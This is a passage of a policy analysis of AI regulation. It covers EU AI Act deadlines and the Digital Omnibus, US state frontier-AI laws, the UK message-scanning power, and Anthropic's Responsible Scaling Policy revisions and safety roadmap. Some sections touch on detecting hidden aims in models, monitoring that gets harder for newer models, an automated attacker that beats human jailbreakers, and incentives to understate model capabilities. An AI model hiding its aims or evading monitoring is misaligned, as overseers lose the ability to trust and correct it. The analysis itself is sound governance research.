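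The table applies the three legal questions to each technique at the level a demanding law would require, and shows what kind of work remains.

| Technique and level | Theoretical objection? | Remaining steps known? | Plausible by a set date? | Kind of work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability that rules out hidden aims | Yes, since an aim may lie in what the tools leave unexplained | Partly; nobody knows how to validate a method on natural aims | No; the 2027 goal covers only "most" problems | Discovery |
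| Safeguards that withstand a stated amount of skilled misuse | None for hosted models | Yes | Yes, on the trend in attack times | Engineering; discovery for open-weight models |
| Weight protection at SL5 | None in principle | Mostly, from RAND's list | Perhaps, if governments help | Engineering, with some hardware research |
| Convincing safety cases for highly capable models | None to the form | For format and review, yes; for the evidence, no | For the document, yes; for a convincing case, no | Discovery, inherited from the other techniques |
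| Mathematical guarantees for a general-purpose model | Yes, since a proof covers only the world it assumes | No | No; for some AI-written software, yes | Discovery |

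## What AI laws have fixed in advance so far

Legislators have mostly avoided writing AI laws that depend on techniques that have not yet been discovered. The laws require companies to write policies, keep records, report accidents and submit to checks, which companies broadly know how to do. The European Union's AI Act, however, set deadlines for many duties before anyone had written the technical standards meant to explain how to meet them, and those deadlines were later postponed.

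### The EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets a loan. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The classification depends on what a system is for, so a simple credit-scoring program can be high-risk. Frontier models come under a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

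The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, let people oversee the system and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no figure for "appropriate". Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were meant to supply the detail. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act.

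The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Commission first asked for standards in 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. In 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the standards bodies were still aiming to have the key ones ready late that year, after the first deadline. The *Joint Letter* from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology firms, counted only 15 of 45 standards published and only eight of 27 member states with a supervisory authority in place. Lobbyists have an interest in such counts, but the EU later also attributed the delay to unfinished standards and missing supervisory authorities.

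A missing standard is a much smaller problem than a missing technique. Banks already had ways to test a lending model for bias, and the Commission pointed out that providers could comply without harmonised standards, which are voluntary. But providers lacked a reliable way to know that they had done enough. The EU missed its date while waiting for committees to write documents and governments to appoint officials, both of which people know how to do. That is a bad sign for any deadline that depends on a discovery. The Act also provides little evidence about whether a deadline can lead to a discovery, because its own deadline didn't require one.

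### A start date that waited for the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, sets out the mechanism. The Commission would first confirm that standards or other tools to help companies comply were available. The duties would then start six months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I systems. If the Commission never confirmed anything, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For an Annex III system, with *D* as the date of the Commission's decision,

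start = the earlier of (*D* + 6 months) and 2 December 2027.

A decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the duties on 1 September. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference.

The Commission defended this design in *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides for member states' officials. It argued that the original timetable had not matched the time the preparatory work needed, and that companies should face the duties once they had tools that offered legal certainty. It said the end dates would keep the timetable predictable, and that it would publish guidelines if the standards were still late.

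Small firms supported delaying enforcement and wanted a longer delay. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked that enforcement against small firms begin no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards and guidance were in place. It argued that large model providers have compliance departments that can handle the uncertainty. According to Niestadt, telecommunications companies asked for a year between the standards and enforcement.

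But if a duty starts when a technical standard is finished, the people writing the standard have less reason to hurry, because companies send many of them. The Commission's end dates would have limited the gain from stalling, unlike a start "no earlier than six months after" the standards with no end date.

The opposing argument was that companies needed dates they could plan around. Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) noted that the proposal contained "no clear test for adequacy", so companies could not tell when the Commission would find the tools good enough. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for fixed dates. So did several governments, whose comments are collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty.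 Denmark agreed, but wanted official guidance at least six months before the duties began.

The largest companies asked for a firm deadline and the smallest for a flexible one. A large company can work out its own way to comply but has to schedule the work, while a small one may have to wait for somebody else to write the method down. CCIA Europe also gave up nothing by asking for fixed dates, because they were the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed.

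Consumer and civil-rights groups opposed any delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that people could be refused loans by a biased model without knowing it. That objection applies to both a conditional date and a later fixed one, since people remain unprotected while the standards bodies finish their work.

The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament both chose fixed dates. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026. The Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, and cited predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates in its announcement of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, delays of 16 and 12 months.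 The legislators attributed the delays to standards, guidance and national authorities not being ready on time, and wrote that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs.

The EU fixed the start dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed, so the duties cannot begin earlier. If the standards bodies deliver in December 2026 as planned, companies will have the standards for nearly a year before they have any duty to meet them. The advantage of fixed dates is that nobody has to decide whether the tools are "adequate", and nobody can delay the duties by delaying a standard. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note of 20 November, advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

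That advice is sensible, but a company could have received it about the first deadline too. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. Early that year, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that companies might not know until May at the earliest whether the delay would happen, and Pinsent Masons was telling its clients to keep planning for August. A company that did so paid for work its rivals could put off, much as Ford did in the 1973 exhaust case. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that moving the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

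The fixed dates could slip again because, as before, the supporting measures may not be ready in time. The legislators wrote that the Commission "should ensure" that they are, but the duties do not depend on it, and some of the guidance will come late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to explain how providers should monitor their systems after sale. That is three months before the first duties apply, and Denmark wanted six. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that Brussels only gave itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

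The delay also exempts more systems. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, provided it does not significantly change the design. A lift controller might be sold under this exemption for many years. An AI developer that updates its products every few months would lose the exemption quickly, but a law with a tightening schedule would still need to specify whether an old model must meet the new limit.

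### "State of the art" clauses

The AI Act also contains duties that can become stricter as safety methods improve, without an amendment. High-risk systems must meet their requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system isn't intended for this can still break the law if such material is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.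 Suppose a provider uses the best filter available in 2027, which blocks 95 per cent of attempts. If a rival shows a year later that another filter blocks 99.5 per cent, the first provider's safeguards may no longer be adequate, even though its product hasn't changed and no legislature has passed a new law.

Unlike Japan's Top Runner programme, a "state of the art" clause has neither a published target nor a lead time. A developer must judge when a new method has become the norm, and it learns that it judged wrongly only if a regulator or court disagrees. A clause that says "generally acknowledged" gives developers some warning, because the phrase suggests that experts must first have accepted the method, which takes time.

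The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further by committing developers that sign it to a state-of-the-art safety framework. The code defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond existing best practice. A developer could reasonably wonder whether the code obliges it to adopt a new method within weeks of reading about it. The code is voluntary, and the EU wrote in the Omnibus that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. But signatories may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

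The code also requires developers to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it, but they write the criteria themselves. One developer could accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and another could insist on 1 in 100,000, and both might satisfy the code if their reasoning was sound.

These clauses don't require the legislature to forecast anything, but they cannot replace a technology-forcing rule because they only require developers to match what somebody has already demonstrated. If nobody can detect hidden aims reliably, a developer can comply by using the best unreliable method. The required level could even fall, unlike a fixed limit such as 1 in 8,000. If the next generation of models is harder to monitor than the present one, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, the best available monitoring will be worse and the clause will require less.

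### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act comes closer to relying on unfinished technology. It requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video so that they can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art.

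Methods of marking AI output existed when the EU passed the Act, but not all of them were robust. A label in an image file disappears when somebody takes a screenshot. A hidden watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, though a determined person may still remove it. Text is harder to mark. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find in a long passage, but the pattern weakens if somebody rewrites the text and barely shows in a short passage.

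The feasibility qualification applies to the quality of the marking, so a provider still has to mark its text even though no available mark is very durable. Because this relief is built into the duty, no provider has to do the impossible or apply for a waiver. But the qualification also gives a provider a reason not to invent a durable watermark for text, since that would make the duty stricter for every provider, including itself.

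The date held for new systems, which have been subject to the marking duty since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027 for them, and two parliamentary committees wanted 2 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. A provider could meet such a date with imperfect marking, but a fixed standard for how durable the marks must be might have forced legislators to either postpone the duty again or ban text generators.

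### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers were already publishing similar policies voluntarily when the law passed, so the means of compliance existed.

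SB 53 prescribes a procedure but lets each developer choose the capability thresholds and safeguards in its own framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework, so a commitment is enforceable only while it stays in the framework. A developer that finds a commitment too expensive can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

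New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required a result but left the courts to define "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this requirement with duties much like California's, including publishing safety policies and reporting incidents quickly.

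Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Unless a law sets a limit for the auditor to apply, the auditor can check only whether a developer has followed its own policy, so a model with a high failure rate could pass if the policy allowed it. Auditors have until 2028 to agree on methods, but the EU's experience with its standards suggests that this work should start well before then.

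The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have relied on private bodies to decide what level of safety was sufficient. The state would license these bodies, each with its own plan for reducing risk, and they would certify developers. A certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits. The bodies could have raised their requirements each year, but the bill would not have required them to, and a developer could have chosen a lenient one.

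US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill sets no score that a model must reach. Instead, the department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. The bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

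### Britain's message-scanning power

The United Kingdom has gone further than any of these by giving a regulator the power to require a technique that did not work when Parliament passed the law. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. This technology typically compares images with a database of known images, or uses an AI classifier to recognise new material.

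Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot scan its contents. The main proposed solution is to check each image on the user's phone before it is encrypted. Security researchers objected that any such check creates an opening that criminals or governments could use for other purposes. Signal threatened to leave the country, and WhatsApp said it would rather be blocked than weaken its encryption.

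Accuracy is a problem even without encryption. To use invented figures, if people sent a billion innocent images a day and a scanner wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false accusations daily. The Act therefore allows Ofcom to require only technology that has met minimum standards of accuracy approved by a minister. Shortly before the bill passed, the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible.

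Like the Commission's first plan for the AI Act, the British law delays the duty until the means to meet it exist, but it sets no end date for the delay, so the power can stay unused indefinitely. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024, 14 months after the British law was enacted, and had issued no orders two years after enactment.

Section 121 also lets Ofcom order a service to use its "best endeavours" to develop suitable technology or find it elsewhere. No other law described here includes such a power, which is a plain case of technology forcing. But a service that tries hard and fails has complied, and if a company considers the goal harmful, it may be difficult to prove that it hasn't tried hard enough.

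### Is there any numerical limit that tightens?

The table compares the provisions that have passed into law with the audit requirement in Illinois SB 315.

| Provision | Applies from | Did the means exist at enactment? | Did the date hold? | Procedure or result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Methods in part, standards no | No, moved by 16 and 12 months | Mostly procedure, plus "appropriate" accuracy |
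| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Mostly; the code of practice came three weeks before | Yes | Procedure |
| EU marking duty | 2 August 2026 | In part | Yes for new systems; four months' grace for others | Result, as far as feasible |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Procedure |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Not yet due | Procedure |
| Illinois SB 315 audits | 2028 | In part | Not yet due | Procedure |
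| UK scanning power | When Ofcom issues an order | Not for encrypted messages | No date set | Result, or an effort to achieve it |

None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate, let alone one that falls each year. Their numbers define who is covered (e.g. 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations, or $500 million in revenue) or how quickly a company must act (e.g. 30 days to publish a change). The UK's accuracy standards could include a numerical limit, but the Act does not schedule any tightening of it.

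Outside frontier AI, the EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles, which rely on AI, suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This limit applies to results, but it is only guidance and does not tighten over time. Carmakers can also compare it with decades of accident records, which frontier AI developers do not have.

China comes closest for general-purpose chatbots. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document to support the country's rules on generative AI. The document calls for at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable, and for a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse. These percentages do not rise over time. Much of what counts as unacceptable is political. The document is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when they decide whether a service may open to the public.

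No AI law in force appears to set a numerical safety threshold that rises over time, although it is possible to put a number on an AI model's behaviour. The Chinese figures were achievable when the committee wrote them because they are lenient. A 90 per cent pass rate allows 1 failure in 10, a hundred times the rate that the invented rule would permit in its first year.

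## What happened when an AI company bound itself in advance

In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic voluntarily bound itself to future safety requirements. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy has since gone through nine versions, and the fifth, in February 2026, dropped that promise.

### The promise of 2023

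The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would be at ASL-3 and would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic reached that point before the protection was ready, it had to pause.

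Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing the rewrite, explains that the company did this because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic promised instead to define the tests for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. The duty to pause also covered the higher levels, so the company had bound itself to requirements it had not written, which would very likely depend on techniques not yet demonstrated.

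A promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky made the case for such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help from it, and delay the model if necessary. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what it would require. The list of thresholds then shows a developer which safeguards it will need and in what order, so it can start the research before the danger arrives. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would try out rules that governments could later adopt. (He is married to Anthropic's president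 and later joined the company, so he was not a neutral observer.)

Within Anthropic, the pressure was supposed to come from product launches. If a model could not go on sale without certain safeguards, everyone who wanted to sell it would want them finished. This works the same way as a technology-forcing rule with a capability trigger, except that Anthropic could also repeal the rule it had to obey.

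### The level that Anthropic could describe

The mechanism seems to have worked for ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for the new safeguards, which combined access controls, real-time classifiers, slower checks afterwards and a procedure for fixing newly found weaknesses. It put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

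The claim is plausible, although a company's praise for its own policy is weak evidence. The work left on ASL-3 was mostly engineering, and Anthropic could list the steps. It did less well with a requirement that depended on a measurement nobody knew how to make. The 2023 policy required tests to leave a sixfold margin, so that they would catch a dangerous ability well before further scaling produced it. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because it could not predict one with any confidence using the techniques it had. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced the figure with informal estimates.

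The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that a tight schedule led to hurried testing. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company activated ASL-3, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard days before having to meet it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

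### The level that nobody defined

As Anthropic neared ASL-3, the ASL-4 tests it had promised to define were nearly due. Version 2.1 of its policy, dated 31 March 2025, dropped that promise. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeping it would have added unnecessary complexity, since dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

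The company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 that May. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported that it had done so without first defining ASL-4, which it had promised to do. However, Anthropic had changed the policy before it activated ASL-3, and version 2.1 described some abilities that would require more than ASL-3, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. But these were descriptions of dangers, and the company acknowledged in February 2026 that its higher levels were still largely undefined. Anthropic therefore complied with the policy in force in May 2025 without doing what it had promised in 2023.

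Anthropic had good reasons not to write the ASL-4 tests in 2023, when the models were simple chatbots. By 2025 it knew much more but still found the task too hard or not worth doing. It also moved from specific rules towards general principles, while *From Principles to Rules* recommends that regulators do the reverse. Version 2.0 of its policy replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and version 3.0 replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a duty to argue that the risk was contained.

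### What version 3.0 gave up and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split this commitment into safeguards Anthropic planned to adopt whatever its rivals did and a more demanding set that it recommended for the whole industry but declined to follow alone. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards.

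Press reports simplified the change. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy does not require a competitor to have released anything for Anthropic to continue. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the latest published by July 2026, retains three conditional commitments.

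| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
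| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them lacks strong safeguards. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one rival's safeguards are weak. The policy therefore does not require Anthropic to delay in what may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 made explicit that it is free to do so.

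The first two commitments also depend on what "highly capable" means. A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the normal gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubled progress is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it noted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

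The company nevertheless concluded that autumn that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing to investors in which Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though the document described that assessment as uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading, but they show how much room for judgement the threshold leaves.

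### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued that a single firm might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited as an example RAND's finding that SL5, security against the most capable states, was not yet possible. The example doesn't quite fit the old policy, which had not clearly required SL5 because its higher levels were undefined. The new industry recommendations call for security of roughly SL4, one level lower, for a model that could automate AI research, and even that would be hard to reach.

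Even if a safeguard is impossible, that alone is no reason to withdraw a promise to pause, because the promise was made for that situation. Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A company that wants to keep its standards high but cannot meet them has to stop, unless stopping would itself do harm.

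Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace and the careful one could lose its ability to do safety research. This is Anthropic's strongest argument, but it assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and that its pause would not slow them down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower makes its rivals slow down too. A theoretical model cannot show that OpenAI or Google would have done so, but Anthropic did not test the question either. Anthropic conceded in its new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

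Later events complicate the argument. In October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the company's prospectus as showing that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. A company can therefore accept a pause whose length it chooses while refusing to promise one of unknown length.

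The pause promise may also have biased the company's judgement. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. If a company must pause when a model reaches a threshold, everyone whose work depends on the next model has a reason to conclude that it falls short. The tests leave so much to interpretation that this incentive can matter even if nobody lies.

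There is some evidence for this worry. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Nine months later, after dropping the pause promise, it announced that it had met a threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Its models had improved a great deal in between, which may fully explain the change. However, Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 without being sure that its model required it, so it does not always resolve doubts in its own favour. But Anthropic could implement ASL-3, and the temptation to understate a model's abilities should be strongest when the required safeguard does not exist.

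A further reason was that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that when one did, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models began passing most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests did not show that the models could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release stronger models before such studies finish. The company could take precautions despite this uncertainty, but it could not use the evidence to persuade others to do so. Governments also did not act as it had hoped, and Anthropic complained that American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

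### Was it a broken promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, made the most detailed case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits the company with admitting the change before it had to act on it. But he thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other in future.

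Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document. That explains changes to test intervals and definitions, but it is less convincing for the policy's central promise, which the company itself called a public commitment. People who took a job at Anthropic or argued against regulation because the company had bound itself could reasonably have expected it to tell them in 2023 if the commitment would hold only while rivals' conduct made it practical to keep. It may be true that keeping a mistaken promise could have been dangerous, but that would justify breaking the promise rather than show that Anthropic never made one.

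The new policy also requires less of the company when it decides whether to go ahead. Mowshowitz, in a second post, objects that Anthropic promises only to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The policy answers part of this objection by requiring the company to publish, every three to six months, a Risk Report that sets out the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case in form. It argues from numbered claims, including that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and lists ways in which it could be wrong. But the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must approve.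 Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to judge it. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave a more mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It describes its initial reaction as "rather negative" and notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and turned security at SL4 into a recommendation for the industry. But it also stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, and it presents the Risk Reports and new safety goals as compensation for what was lost. This assessment is fair but incomplete, because existing safeguards use demonstrated techniques and the old promise mattered most for techniques that did not yet exist.

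Criticism sharpened as the company prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that AI that can build itself was their competitive advantage. Public shareholders will give the company another reason to avoid promises that could halt its main product.

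### Goals in place of commitments

Anthropic replaced the pause promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It says it will openly grade its progress on these public goals, but that they are not hard commitments. Missing one does not delay a model. The company hopes that publishing dates will still push its teams to cooperate, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

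The table shows the record up to late November 2026. Its sources are Anthropic's roadmap, last revised on 19 October, and the roadmap's archive, *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
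| List the parts, costs and timing of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to specific weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
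| Find jailbreaks better than all bug-bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October |
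| Policy proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open; added in October |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not publishing one | 15 January 2027 | Open; added in October |

On paper this is a good record, and the change log is unusually frank. Some of the goals were easy, since a company can nearly always finish an internal report or choose a project by a given date. The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it, calling it a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the best submissions from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. In 24 comparisons, covering eight forbidden questions and three generations of classifier, the automated attacker did better in 23 and tied in one. It took one or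 two days, while people had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic met this research goal ahead of its date, though it also set the test and judged the result. Success was easier to measure than in much safety research, because an attack either gets past a classifier or doesn't, and the human results set a clear standard to beat. Finding a weakness is also easier than building a safeguard that has none.

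The security project shows an advantage and a drawback of a flexible date. In May Anthropic postponed the project by four and a half months to put people on more urgent security work, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolated ones soon. It counted the project as broadly achieved, though it had done little on physical security, which the original goal included. A rigid deadline would have prevented that, but it would also have stopped the company from moving staff to work it thought more valuable.

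The constitution goal is the most relevant to hidden aims. Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company kept the public version up to date and used interpretability in its assessments, but it tested its own arguments for the models' alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would work best for alignment. Since October the roadmap has contained no dated alignment goal beyond a plan to keep the published constitution current, although alignment needs a discovery more than security, safeguards or policy papers do, and those all have dates.

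Anthropic also met the capability threshold before completing the goals meant to prepare for it. In the roadmap, it described automated AI research as plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to complete most of the listed goals by then. When it announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, the central records and the automated investigations were both unfinished. Its policy lists the records among the safeguards planned for that level.

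### What a statute would change

A statute would address Anthropic's complaint about rivals within the country's reach. If every developer there had to pause at the same threshold, a careful one would not fall behind the others by pausing. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would best carry out its recommendations. Developers abroad could still go ahead, so the same argument would apply to a country acting alone. A government could also help with the parts of model-weight security that no company can manage alone.

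A law could reduce a developer's incentive to understate its model's abilities by having someone outside the company run the tests. Some incentive would remain, because the developer would still know the model best and would have even more to lose from a bad result. A law would also be harder to amend than a company's own policy. Anthropic needed only its own leadership and board to give up the pause, whereas a legislature has to vote in public. A firm that doubts it can win that vote has more reason to invest in safeguards.

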